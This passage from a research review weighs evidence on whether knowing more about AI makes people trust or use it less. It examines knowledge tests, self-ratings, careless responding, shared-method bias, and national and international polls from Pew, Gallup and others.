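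Inouzhe Valdes suggests that the split between tools arises because people with low scores are more inclined to try a range of unfamiliar AI products, though not necessarily to use them often. That would fit the theory about magic if novelty is part of what makes AI seem magical. The split may also arise partly because people differ in what they count as AI. The survey gave the design service Canva and the meditation app Headspace as examples. Someone who knows a lot about AI might reasonably think that a recorded meditation isn't AI and answer "never", while someone who knows less might accept the survey's examples. The data can't establish either explanation, and the reanalysis doesn't bear directly on the other six studies, which measured receptivity in other ways.

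### Careless answers as a rival explanation

Careless responding could also produce a link of this kind. Psychiatric researchers have shown that it does so in their surveys, but nobody seems to have published or tested this explanation for AI literacy, so applying it here is conjecture.

*Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures* (Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 386 people recruited online, who played a learning game and completed several questionnaires about their mental health. The questionnaires included hidden check items, for which some answers were impossible or highly improbable. Eighty-five people (22%) chose such an answer at least once. They averaged 10.2 on a scale of manic symptoms, compared with 3.9 for everyone else. Few people have these symptoms, so people who answer at random appear unwell.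 Careless people may also do badly at the game, which creates a false correlation between illness and poor performance. The correlation disappeared when the researchers excluded everyone who had chosen an impossible or improbable answer.

Careless answers produce a false correlation only when the symptom is rare. Sarna and colleagues give the example of a symptom that 10% of people have. On a five-point scale whose lowest option is "almost never", 10% of attentive people will report some degree of the symptom, compared with 80% of people who answer at random. In a simulation by Zorowitz and colleagues with 15% careless participants, the false correlation was −0.31 for a rare symptom and practically zero for a common one.

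In Study 3, the AI test corresponds to the learning game, and the little-used tools correspond to the rare symptoms. Suppose 20 of the 401 participants, or 5%, answered at random. They would average about 4 right answers and a usage score of 3. To match the averages in the paper, the other 381 would need to average about 13 right answers and a usage score of 1.7. Even if knowledge and use were unrelated among those 381, a line fitted to all 401 would slope down by about 0.10 per right answer, close to the 0.095 that Tully and colleagues found.

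This explanation also predicts the difference Inouzhe Valdes found between tools. Random answers stand out for image generators and sleep apps, which most people never use, but not for writing assistants, which many people use often.

Careless responding also predicts the direction of the reversal in Study 7. *Careless Responding Threatens Factorial Analytic Results and Construct Validity of Personality Measure* points out that random answers average out near the middle of a scale. If most attentive people want a person to provide end-of-life care and AI to manage hotel bookings, people who answer at random will seem more favorable toward AI than attentive people in the first case and less favorable in the second.

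There are good reasons to doubt that carelessness explains everything. Careless answers usually weaken correlations between scales, as *More than just noise* notes, because they contain no information about what the scales measure. They create a correlation only when careless people score differently from everyone else on both scales.

The spread of test scores also limits how much of Study 3's slope random clicking can explain. Twenty random clickers would account for about two-thirds of the variance in scores, leaving the other 381 people with a standard deviation of less than 1.5 questions. Attentive people probably differ more than that. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave the same test to 270 Americans who had passed an attention check. None scored below 6, and the standard deviation was 2.06. If the attentive people in Study 3 varied as much, the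 sample could include only about six random clickers, enough to produce roughly a third of the slope.

Careless answering would have to be far more common to explain the results of some of the other studies. If the average rating in Study 4 was one point below the midpoint of the scale, more than a quarter of the sample would have had to answer at random to produce the link. In Study 7, about a fifth would have had to answer at random to produce the difference between the two kinds of task.

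Tully and colleagues used attention checks of varying quality. In Studies 3, 4, 5 and 7, the checks came only at the start. The student study had one near the end, which told students to tick "married" whatever their marital status, and 41.9% failed it. The link was still significant without those students. Study 6 had the strongest safeguards. The researchers excluded 72 people at the end of the survey, including 35 who admitted to answering at random, and still found a correlation of −0.19. However, Zorowitz and colleagues report that guidelines in personality psychology advise against checks that tell people which answer to choose, and recommend improbable statements instead. None of the seven studies seems to have used such statements.

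Anyone could use the data that Tully and colleagues have published to test whether a few people clicking at random produced the link between AI knowledge and use. The simplest check is to drop everyone who scored close to the guessing level, say seven or fewer out of 17, and refit the line. The slope should hardly change if each extra bit of knowledge really lowers use by the same amount, but most of it should disappear if the link comes from random clicking. A second check would use the easiest questions, such as the one that asks which of four things is *not* a likely future use of AI (the answer is time travel). People who get that wrong and also report using all five kinds of tool about equally often probably weren't reading.

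As things stand, carelessness probably inflates the link in Study 3 and is unlikely to explain all of it in Studies 4 and 7.

### Other studies that used tests

Other recent studies have used knowledge tests, but their results are weaker or less direct. Jagemann, Baudisch and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Preferences for AI-Based Smart Home Medical Emergency Detection Among German Adults*, surveyed 300 people in early 2024 about home systems that detect falls and heart attacks. In each of 15 rounds, participants chose one of three systems or none. The systems differed in price, accuracy, type of sensor and location, and in whether AI, relatives or a care service would examine the data. Jagemann and colleagues used these choices to work out how much each person valued each feature. Participants also took a 31-question test and averaged 41%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

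Jagemann and colleagues found that 62% of the 270 people in the relevant analysis preferred AI to humans for examining the data. People who scored two standard deviations higher on the test had 0.58 times the odds of preferring AI (p = 0.04). This agrees with the main finding of Tully and colleagues, but the evidence is weak. Expressed as a probability, the difference was 11 percentage points and no longer significant (p = 0.10), and the full set of predictors, which included age, income and health, did no better than chance at explaining who preferred AI. Careless answers are less of a concern here, because 155 of the original 455 people had already been removed for rushing or failing an attention check.

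If the result is real, it is hard to explain with the theory about magic, because watching sensor readings for signs of a fall is pattern recognition, much like the tasks for which better-informed people in Study 7 were keener on AI. The results may differ because a missed heart attack is more serious than a badly scaled recipe, or because the human alternative was a relative or a professional carer.

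Mao and colleagues studied trust using the 17-question test from the 2025 paper. In July 2026 they showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant, with either one function or three, beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. Participants then rated how intelligent and how human the assistant seemed, and how much they trusted its ability, its honesty and its concern for their interests. People who found the assistant more intelligent trusted it more in all three respects, and this was about equally true of high and low scorers on the test. Knowledge made a clear difference to only one of the ten relationships the study examined. People who knew more were quicker to see an assistant with three functions as more versatile. Mao and colleagues do not report whether high scorers trusted the assistant more or less overall, so the study shows only that knowledge did not noticeably change how trust related to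 people's other views of the assistant. Participants also scored high on the test, averaging 13.5 out of 17, and the results might have been different with more people who know little about AI.

Finney and colleagues found the clearest null result in the largest sample, where new American students' test scores had a correlation of −0.04 with their use of AI for academic work. Tully and colleagues found a correlation of −0.23 in their student study, but they asked about an imagined offer of a chatbot rather than actual use. That difference may explain the gap, but the gap could also arise if knowledge mainly affects how people respond to AI that is new to them. This would fit Study 3, where the link was weakest for the tool that people knew best.

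## Studies that ask people to rate their own knowledge

Researchers who ask people to rate their own knowledge of AI, instead of testing it, mostly find the opposite of what Tully and colleagues found. People who rate their AI literacy highly tend to trust and use AI more. The nurses studied by Liu and colleagues fit this pattern, as do the respondents to several much larger surveys.

### Confidence, trust and use

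The strongest link comes from China. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 934 adults in December 2025 to develop a new trust scale, and compared their trust scores with their self-rated AI literacy. After controls for age, gender, education, employment, place of residence and years online, the standardized coefficient was 0.690. Someone one standard deviation more trusting than average would therefore rate their own literacy about 0.69 standard deviations above average. Trust was much more weakly linked to how often (0.308) and how widely (0.178) people used AI.

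The trust score averages three subscales. Instrumental trust is the belief that AI tools are capable, consistent and meet one's needs. Relational trust is the belief that they are socially competent and can show care and warmth. The third subscale, transparency-grounded trust, consists of conditional statements such as "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs." Someone who distrusts every chatbot could strongly agree with that statement, which would raise their trust score. When Lai and colleagues put all three subscales into one model, people with higher transparency scores used AI less often and less widely, but still rated their literacy higher. A third of the "trust" score therefore seems to measure something closer to caution, and the 0.690 overstates how clearly the study links feeling literate with trusting AI. The sample was also young (29 on average)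 and included only people who had heard of generative AI.

In Italy, people who use chatbots rate their own knowledge much higher than non-users rate theirs. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,906 Italian-speaking adults, 1,533 of whom had used a chatbot in the past year. Respondents rated six statements about "language technologies", which include chatbots, translation software and voice assistants. On five of them, such as feeling prepared to use the technology and knowing its limitations, users scored 0.64 to 0.93 standard deviations higher than non-users. On the sixth, being able to tell machine-written text from human writing, the gap was only 0.22, and users' average rating was neutral.

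Confidence may lead people to use chatbots, or using chatbots may make them confident. Of the 373 non-users, 151 said they didn't know that chatbots existed or weren't able to use them, so a lack of confidence probably keeps some people away. The other 222 preferred not to use them or saw no need. Among users, self-rated literacy correlated only modestly with the number of different things people did with chatbots (*r* = 0.29). The survey's respondents were volunteers, and 69% had a degree, compared with about 15% of Italians, so the gap between users and non-users may differ in the population as a whole.

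The largest of these surveys is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which covers 48,340 people in 47 countries. It reports that people with higher AI literacy use AI more, trust it more and accept it more readily. It measures literacy mostly by asking people about their own understanding, skill and training. Three in five said they could use AI effectively, yet half didn't know that common applications such as social media rely on AI.

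The same pattern appears between groups of countries. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* puts self-reported AI literacy at 64% in emerging economies and 46% in advanced ones. Three in five people in emerging economies trusted AI systems, compared with two in five in advanced economies. Both differences remained after controls for age and education. However, the online panels in emerging economies overrepresented young, urban and university-educated people, and the controls would not remove the effect of living in a city.

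Literacy appears to be much less strongly linked to trust than other influences are. In *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?*, Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026) quote the coefficients from the global study's statistical model of trust: 0.11 for literacy, confidence and training combined, 0.23 for perceived benefits, and 0.62 for confidence in the institutions that develop and regulate AI. The 0.11 may understate the role of literacy, because people who feel skilled may see more benefits and trust AI for that reason. The 0.62 may be inflated, because confidence in the companies that make AI is close to trust in AI itself.

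Lucau and colleagues also show that people in a country can use technology widely and feel confident with it without having high trust in AI. In 2025, 48.4% of Danes had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 17.8% of Romanians. In a 2024 survey, 89% of Danes and 56% of Romanians considered themselves skilled enough to use digital technology in daily life. Yet Romanians trusted AI slightly more, averaging 4.1 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.8 for Danes. Self-rated knowledge of AI was similar in the two countries, so the comparison is more informative about general digital confidence than about AI literacy.

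Self-rated knowledge doesn't explain how trust has changed, either. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed 17 countries in late 2022 and again two years later. The share of employees using AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while trust fell in most of the countries. In Brazil, the share of people who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 71% to 44%. People's self-reported understanding of AI hardly changed over the same period. The report suggests that experience of AI's mistakes made people more realistic. That would fit the calibration account, but the survey can't confirm it because it didn't measure how accurate the tools were.

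These surveys may also hide a small group of confident sceptics, like the one in the British survey about genetics. To check, researchers would need to compare the self-ratings of strong opponents, strong supporters and people in between.

### How well self-ratings match test scores

Self-ratings appear to be a poor substitute for tests of AI knowledge. Verí pooled three studies in which German-speaking adults rated their own knowledge and took a test, and found a correlation of 0.055 between the ratings and the scores. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.047 to 0.156. Even at the top of that range, self-ratings would account for only about 2.4% of the variation in test scores.

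| Study | People | Correlation between self-rating and test |
|---|---|---|
| Koch and colleagues, 2024 | 120 | 0.21 |
| Markus and colleagues, 2025 | 514 | 0.04 |
| Markus and colleagues, 2026 | 2,131 | 0.05 |

The evidence comes from only three studies, all from one research program and using versions of the same self-rating questionnaire. The largest provides 77% of the weight in the pooled result, but its reported figures are inconsistent. With 2,131 people, a correlation of 0.05 should have a p-value of about 0.02, but the published p-value is 0.11, which would fit a sample of about 1,000. Without that study, the pooled correlation rises to 0.107, with an interval (−0.747 to 0.828) too wide to rule out a strong correlation in either direction.

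Still, the tests probably do measure AI knowledge, even though their scores correlate only weakly with people's ratings of their own knowledge. The 2025 test correlated at 0.58 with another test of AI knowledge, and its short version from 2026 correlated at 0.59.

Two studies from outside that program also found weak agreement. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of self-rating with three kinds of tested knowledge among 288 teachers, and the 12 correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Some teachers overestimated their knowledge, some underestimated it and some were about right. When Verí added the average of these correlations to the pool, the result rose only to 0.079.

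The other study is Das, Thompson and Bego's *Incoming Engineering Students' GenAI Literacy* (2026). In the first week of their course at the University of Louisville, 212 students answered 11 questions from GLAT, the test of generative AI knowledge, and rated themselves on ten statements adapted from AILS. The two scores correlated at 0.07. Test scores correlated somewhat with students' ratings of their awareness of AI (*r* = 0.20), but not with their ratings of how well they used it (*r* = −0.05).

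Das and colleagues then split the students by experience. The more experienced half rated their knowledge higher (0.68 against 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1) but got fewer questions right (55% against 60%). The difference on the test is only about half a question, and the label "experienced" is loose, since more than half of that group had done no more than deliberately use generative AI "more than a few times".

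The test was also unreliable, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.53, and unreliable measures make correlations look smaller than they are. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. With 0.53 for the test and 0.77 for the self-ratings, this gives 0.07 ÷ 0.64, or about 0.11, so measurement error explains little of the mismatch.

If self-ratings and test scores are almost unrelated, higher self-ratings can go with more trust in AI while higher test scores go with less, even in the same group of people. Verí describes a test of 800 adults in Israel by Klein-Avraham and colleagues, in which people who knew more about how to judge AI-generated information, or about AI's place in society, trusted generative AI less.

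### Shared-method bias

When people answer questions about their own skill and about AI in the same questionnaire, something other than knowledge or trust can affect both answers. Researchers call this shared-method bias. Some people agree with almost any statement. Others are generally confident and rate both themselves and their chosen tools highly. Someone who enjoys using a chatbot may mostly remember the sessions that went well, and credit both the chatbot and their own skill.

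The size of the effect depends on how much of each score comes from the shared tendency. Suppose it accounts for a share *s* of the variation in both self-rated literacy and trust, and that the rest of the two scores correlates at ρ. The correlation a researcher observes is then

*r* = *s* + (1 − *s*)ρ

If *s* is 0.20, the two scores will correlate at 0.20 even if nothing else connects them. Removing this shared part would reduce the correlation between the nurses' self-rated literacy and their willingness to use AI from 0.38 to a little over 0.2. The Chinese coefficient of 0.690, treated as a correlation, would still be about 0.61. Shared-method bias could produce all of the Chinese result only if the tendency accounted for 69% of the variation in both scores, which seems far too much for a habit of agreeing. General enthusiasm for AI could plausibly account for more of the variation than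 that habit could.

The wording of the questions adds to the problem. One AILS statement is about being able to use AI skilfully in daily work, and one of the trust statements in the Chinese survey is about AI tools understanding and meeting the respondent's needs. Anyone who has recently had good results with a chatbot has a reason to agree with both.

Reverse-worded statements, which are meant to offset the habit of agreeing, often work badly. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports how 121 people rated themselves on eight statements about AI. Fifteen of them strongly agreed with the only negatively worded statement, that they are never alert to privacy and security issues when using AI. After reverse scoring, that statement correlated at only 0.19 with the total of the other seven. Some of the fifteen may be careless about privacy, but others probably missed the word "never" or agreed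 out of habit. Das and colleagues had similar trouble and dropped two reversed statements, which made their scale more consistent but left only one statement on which habitual agreement would lower a student's score.

Measuring AI literacy with a test can reduce shared-method bias, and a review of studies of university students gives some idea of the difference this makes. Wan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian meta-analysis of the association between AI literacy and self-efficacy*, combined 36 studies with 25,251 participants. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can succeed at something, such as using AI, studying or starting a business. Its overall correlation with AI literacy was 0.495. The average correlation was 0.52 in the 21 studies that used established self-rating scales of AI literacy, but 0.14 in the one study that used a test.

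A single study can't show how large the drop would usually be, especially as the 36 results varied far more than expected by chance. Part of the drop may also come from overlap between the measures rather than from response habits. "I can use AI skilfully" is a belief about one's own ability, and so is AI self-efficacy, so correlating self-rated AI literacy with AI self-efficacy is close to correlating two answers to the same question.

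Overlap in content can't fully explain the link either, because it should make the link strongest for confidence in using AI. Wan and colleagues found an average of 0.53 for confidence in using AI, but 0.61 for confidence in starting a business and 0.71 for confidence in one's creativity. The higher figures could mean that people who feel capable in one respect tend to feel capable in others. But the 0.71 comes from only three studies, and three studies with home-made or combined literacy scales have the same average and interval. They are probably the same three, in which case the high figure could be due to the scales rather than to creativity.

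### Practical skill

Self-ratings may capture skills that a knowledge test misses. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may know how to phrase a request, when to start again and which tasks usually go wrong. That person may still be unable to define a token (the unit of text that a language model processes), which the Louisville students had to do for full marks.

Regular users could also lose a mark on a question about whether generative AI is unlikely to summarize the latest financial market trends accurately in real time. The answer marked correct was that it is unlikely, because its training data may be out of date. But by autumn 2025, when the students took the test, the main chatbots could search the web. Regular users would have been more likely to know this and to choose an answer marked wrong, which could account for part of the half-question gap between the two groups.

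There is less evidence that people's general ratings of their own skill predict how well they work with AI. GLAT's developers gave 83 people their test and asked them to rate their own ChatGPT skill. The test scores better predicted performance on tasks done with generative AI. The self-ratings had a slightly negative relation to performance that could easily be due to chance. This is one small study, but it directly tested whether self-ratings predict performance.

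Questions about habits may work better than questions about ability. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire by Lau and colleagues about how people check AI's answers, how motivated they are to understand them and how much they reflect on their use of AI. People who scored higher were more accurate at judging whether claims were true in a fact-checking task that used a GPT model. "I check the sources" is easier to answer accurately than "I am good at evaluating AI", because people only need to remember what they do and report it honestly. To rate their ability, they also need a standard to compare it with.

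People also differ in how generously they rate themselves. Among the Italian chatbot users, those with some training in AI rated their literacy higher than those without, as one would expect if self-ratings partly reflect learning. But Savoldi and colleagues found that the difference was smaller for women than for men. Women may have gained less from their training, or they may have gained as much and rated themselves more modestly. Self-ratings can't show which explanation is right, so using them to decide who needs training could lead to the wrong people being chosen.

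For some purposes, though, researchers should measure confidence, because a test score would not show whether people feel able to start using chatbots. Of the Italian non-users who said they lacked the knowledge or ability to use chatbots, 70% said that help understanding and using them would make them more likely to start.

If self-ratings reflect practical skill to some extent, part of the link between self-ratings and trust could be justified. People who get good results from AI have good reason to feel skilled and to trust it, at least for the tasks they have tried. Lai and colleagues interviewed students and teachers at a Chinese high school, and some described trusting AI selectively in this way. One used AI drafts for unimportant work but checked specialized answers against academic sources. On a questionnaire about AI in general, that person might give the same ratings as someone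 who never checks anything.

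## National polls: education, awareness and use

Many of the samples described so far consisted of students, paid online workers or volunteers, who may not think about AI as the wider public does. National polls avoid much of this problem. For example, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. The respondents came from a panel that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, recruits mainly by writing to randomly chosen home addresses. The researchers weighted the answers to match the population on age, education, race, internet use and other characteristics. The sample is still imperfect because most people Pew approaches never join the panel or later drop out, leaving a cumulative response rate of 3%.

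Pollsters ask how much people have heard about AI, whether they use it and how far they went in school, but seldom test what they know about it. Someone can hear a lot about AI from headlines about job losses without knowing how it works.

### Rising awareness and rising concern

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 52% of American adults are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. The share who are more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%. Over the same period, Americans heard more about AI.

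| Year | Heard or read "a lot" about AI | More concerned than excited |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 37% |
| 2022 | 26% | 38% |
| 2023 | 33% | 52% |
| 2024 | 40% | 51% |
| 2025 | 47% | 50% |
| 2026 | 48% | 52% |

Chatbot use has risen too, from 33% of adults in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026, although Pew changed the wording of the question in between.

The timing of these changes does not fit the idea that learning about AI makes people worry. Almost all the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the share who had heard a lot about AI grew by seven points. That share grew by another 15 points over the next three years, while concern stayed flat. The correlation between awareness and concern is 0.72 across the five years with both figures and −0.40 without 2022, but both correlations rest on too few years to mean much.

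Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, reports similar timing. Attitudes shifted suddenly between the 2022 and 2023 polls, around the arrival of ChatGPT, and have changed little since. This looks more like a reaction to an event than gradual learning. People may have reacted to what they learned about chatbots, to news coverage or to the thought of losing their jobs, and a trend line can't distinguish between these explanations.

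A more basic problem with comparing trends is that each poll describes the public as a whole, so the people who became better informed may not be the ones who became worried. If, between 2022 and 2026, 22 people in every 100 had learned a lot about AI and stayed calm, while 14 others had learned nothing and become worried, Pew would have reported the same figures for those two years.

### Comparing people within one survey

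A better test is to compare well-informed and less informed people in the same survey. Gottfried and colleagues did this, asking people how they expected AI to affect society and themselves over the next 20 years. The table leaves out those who expected equal amounts of good and bad.

| Heard or read about AI | Society: positive | Society: negative | Society: not sure | Self: positive | Self: negative | Self: not sure |
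|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 20% | 39% | 8% | 29% | 31% | 12% |
| A little | 13% | 41% | 16% | 17% | 31% | 24% |
| Nothing | 10% | 25% | 50% | 8% | 17% | 53% |

People who had heard a lot about AI were about as likely to expect harm as people who had heard a little, but they were more likely to expect good and less likely to be unsure. Only 127 people had heard nothing, and half of them had no opinion, which makes the group seem the least worried. Among people with an opinion, 51% of those who had heard nothing expected harm to society, compared with 48% of those who had heard a little and 43% of those who had heard a lot.

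These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much rising awareness could have changed public opinion. If people at each level of awareness had held their 2026 views since 2022, the growth in awareness over that period would have raised the share expecting harm to society by about one percentage point and the share expecting good by about two. Concern rose by 14 points over the same period, a much larger change, although the comparison is loose because the questions differ.

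However, the table does not control for other variables, such as income. Among Americans with higher incomes, 60% had heard a lot about AI, compared with 44% of those with lower incomes. The higher-income group was also more hopeful about AI's effect on society (23% vs. 14%). Income may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of awareness.

Education shows a similar pattern. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and asked them to rate AI's risks and benefits for society on five-point scales. The share who gave risk one of the top two ratings was 48% among people with no more than a high school education, 49% among those with some college and 48% among those with a four-year degree. For benefits, the shares were 21%, 26% and 28%. Graduates were also more likely to support industry funding for AI research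 (61%) than the least educated group (39%).

Graduates may see more benefit in AI because they gain more from it. Workers with a bachelor's degree are among the most likely to use AI in their jobs, according to Pew Research Center. Graduates may also have more faith in science generally. Eom and colleagues grouped respondents by how much authority they gave science, and 37% of the highest group rated AI's benefits highly, compared with 18% of the lowest. That gap is more than twice as wide as the one between education groups, but it is partly a result of how scientific authority was measured, since the measure includes the belief that science and technology benefit society.

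The same survey included statements that come closer to testing knowledge. 9% of respondents agreed that AI never makes things up if it is connected to the internet, while 68% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Splitting attitudes by answers like these would be more useful than splitting them by years of schooling, but Eom and colleagues do not report that comparison.

One American poll, by the Future of Life Institute (2025), does report results by AI knowledge. People with a high knowledge score were more likely than others to regard AI's risks as good reasons not to develop it. The institute campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, and the poll was about AI that would match or surpass human experts. Someone could like today's chatbots and still not want a company to build AI that capable, so the result conflicts less with Pew's than it first seems to.

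### What use goes with

Attitudes toward AI differ much more by use than by awareness or schooling. In an international poll published by Google, 86% of people who use AI "a lot" were more excited about its possibilities than concerned about its risks, compared with 69% of users in general and 29% of non-users. Google sells AI, and the poll's format probably exaggerated the contrast, because the excited and concerned shares add up to 100% in each group, leaving no room for people who feel both equally. Ipsos found that excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common worldwide and that the same people often feel both.

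A bigger difficulty is that attitudes also affect use. Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans who don't use chatbots why not. Major reasons included lack of interest (60%), concern about their personal information (54%) and distrust of chatbots' accuracy (45%). Only 29% said not knowing how to use them was a major reason. If people who distrust AI avoid it, users will be more favourable towards it than non-users even if using AI never changes anyone's mind.

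### Age, gender and party

Young adults in the US are more familiar with AI than older adults, but also more pessimistic about it. In the February 2026 survey, 66% of Americans under 30 used chatbots and 61% had heard a lot about AI, compared with 23% and 36% of those aged 65 and over. Yet 48% of the under-30s expected AI to harm society and 14% expected it to do good, compared with 35% and 15% of the older group. Older people were more often unsure, which explains some of the difference, but among people with an opinion the young were still more pessimistic (52% against 44%).

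The size of the age gap depends on the question. When Pew asks people whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI, those aged 65 and over are still at least as likely as those under 30 to say they are more concerned, at 59% compared with 55%. But concern has risen most among the under-30s, from 31% in 2021 to 42% in 2023, then 39%, 47% and finally 55%. Most of the rise among older groups had happened by 2023.

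Worry about jobs may explain much of this. McClain and Park found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Among people aged 65 and over, the share rose only from 58% to 63%. A trainee accountant could know as much about AI as a retired teacher and still have more to fear from it. Young people may also see drawbacks in their own use. Gottfried and colleagues found that a quarter of under-30s said chatbots helped their creativity and a fifth said they hurt it, whereas older groups leaned more clearly toward saying they helped.

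None of this shows that using chatbots makes young people pessimistic, because the published breakdowns compare age groups, not young users with young non-users. The heaviest users under 30 could be the most hopeful members of a generally pessimistic age group. Views within age groups also seem mixed. In Eom and colleagues' results, people aged 26 to 35 were the most likely to rate AI's benefits highly (31%), and 53% of them also rated its risks highly.

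Women are more wary of AI than men. In the Pew survey, 11% of women and 22% of men expected AI to be good for society, while 43% of women and 36% of men expected it to be bad. Pew has also found gender differences among AI experts. Different levels of use can't explain much of the gap among the public, because nearly as many women (47%) as men (50%) now use chatbots. Men are more likely to use them daily, however (27% against 20%).

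Awareness doesn't explain much of the 11-point gap in optimism between men and women either. Men were 14 points more likely to have heard a lot about AI, and people who had heard a lot were seven points more likely than those who had heard a little to expect AI to be good for society. Multiplying these two differences accounts for about one point of the gap. This assumes that awareness matters equally for both sexes, but even if it mattered three times as much, most of the gap would remain.

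Political party has made little difference to Americans' views of AI. Eom and colleagues found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans rated the risk to society highly. The identity account predicts that knowledge increases disagreement between groups only after they have taken sides, so on this evidence it should not yet apply to AI in the United States. But a partisan gap may be emerging. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, whereas two years earlier the parties did not differ meaningfully.

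### Comparing countries

The broadest recent comparison is a worldwide survey that Gallup is conducting for Microsoft. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) finds that optimism about AI outweighed concern across the first 37 countries, although worry was high in Western ones. Gallup questioned about 1,000 people in each country between April and July, according to Begeek's *IA : aux États-Unis, même les usagers quotidiens restent inquiets* (2026). *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries. The exceptions were the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

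Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that rich countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". The Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta were among the most worried. Yet people who often used AI tended to worry less and trust it more than others did.

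A country where more people use AI can be more worried about it overall, even if daily users in each country are less worried than everyone else. In an invented example, half the people in one country use AI every day, and 60% of daily users and 80% of everyone else are worried. In a second country, a fifth use it every day, and 20% of daily users and 40% of everyone else are worried. Overall, 70% of people are worried in the first country and 36% in the second, although daily users are 20 points less worried than everyone else in both. Something other than use, perhaps the news or the job market, makes both groups more worried in the first country.

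The ecological fallacy is inferring how individuals differ from how groups differ. Because of it, the 27-country comparison by Tully and colleagues can't show that better-informed people are less receptive to AI. The same problem undermines the argument from Pew's trend lines, which compares years instead of countries. Begeek reports that 68% of daily AI users in the United States are worried, but without the figure for Americans who use AI less, readers can't tell whether use reassures people.

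Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a survey of 25 countries, provides an example of the fallacy. Tangermann reports in *Désabusé et Méfiant* that about half of adults in several rich countries had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with only 19% of Indians, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). Comparing only the United States and India would suggest that hearing more about AI makes people worry, which is hard to reconcile with Tangermann's report that better-educated adults tended to be more excited about it.

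South Korea doesn't fit this pattern either. It is rich and technologically advanced, but only 16% of its people were more concerned than excited, the lowest share Axios mentions. Western countries also differ from one another. In YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, 40% to 49% of young people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States were worried about AI's effect on their future careers, compared with 23% to 38% in the Western European countries.

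Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, told Gault that worry about AI seems to be uniquely Western, but had not yet seen results for Germany or France. India, Australia and Malaysia are also not among the first 37 countries. Diego-Rosell suggested that people in Egypt, Palestine and the United States who already feel stressed may carry that stress over to AI, but noted that the data can't show how much of their reaction is about AI itself. Diego-Rosell was equally careful about whether frequent use leads to trust and lower worry or the other way around.

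Survey questions can also be clear and relevant in one country but confusing in another, because awareness and use of AI vary so much (Lau and Nugroho, *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*). Results also depend on which question pollsters ask. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who were nervous about them also rose, to 52%. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), which covers Pew's latest 37-country survey, reports pessimism about jobs and inequality alongside a mixture of excitement and concern.

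### The headline of August 2026

On August 1, 2026, the technology site Futurism claimed in a headline that learning more about AI makes people want it out of their lives. The article, *The More People Learn About AI* (Wilkins, 2026), relied mainly on two findings from an annual poll by Gallup and Bentley University. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good had risen from 31% in 2025 to 39%, and the share who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI had risen from 64% in 2024 to 70%.

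The figures are accurate, and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports the same ones from a May survey of 3,270 adults. But they are two more trends in the public as a whole, and the article does not report whether the people who felt knowledgeable were the ones who saw more harm. Respondents also rated their own knowledge, and self-ratings are a poor guide to test scores.

The inference looks weaker against the longer series. The share seeing more harm was 40% in 2023, so the 2026 figure is a return to an earlier level. Auto Remarketing's *Survey* reported in 2024 that the share had fallen to 31%. That year, Gallup's Stephanie Marken drew the opposite lesson from the same poll, saying that concern about AI's harmfulness had decreased as Americans became more familiar with it (PR Newswire, *Public desire for businesses to speak out hits new low*). If concern can either fall or rise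 as familiarity grows, neither trend is good evidence of familiarity's effect.

In the 2024 poll, 31% of the people who considered themselves most knowledgeable about AI said it did more harm than good, the same share as in the whole public, and 22% said it did more good than harm. The 22% looks high because at most 12% of all adults saw more good in the following year's poll, in which 31% saw more harm and 57% saw equal amounts of each (Gallup, 2025). According to HR Dive, the announcement of the 2024 results also stated that Americans tend to be less sceptical of AI when they know more about it.

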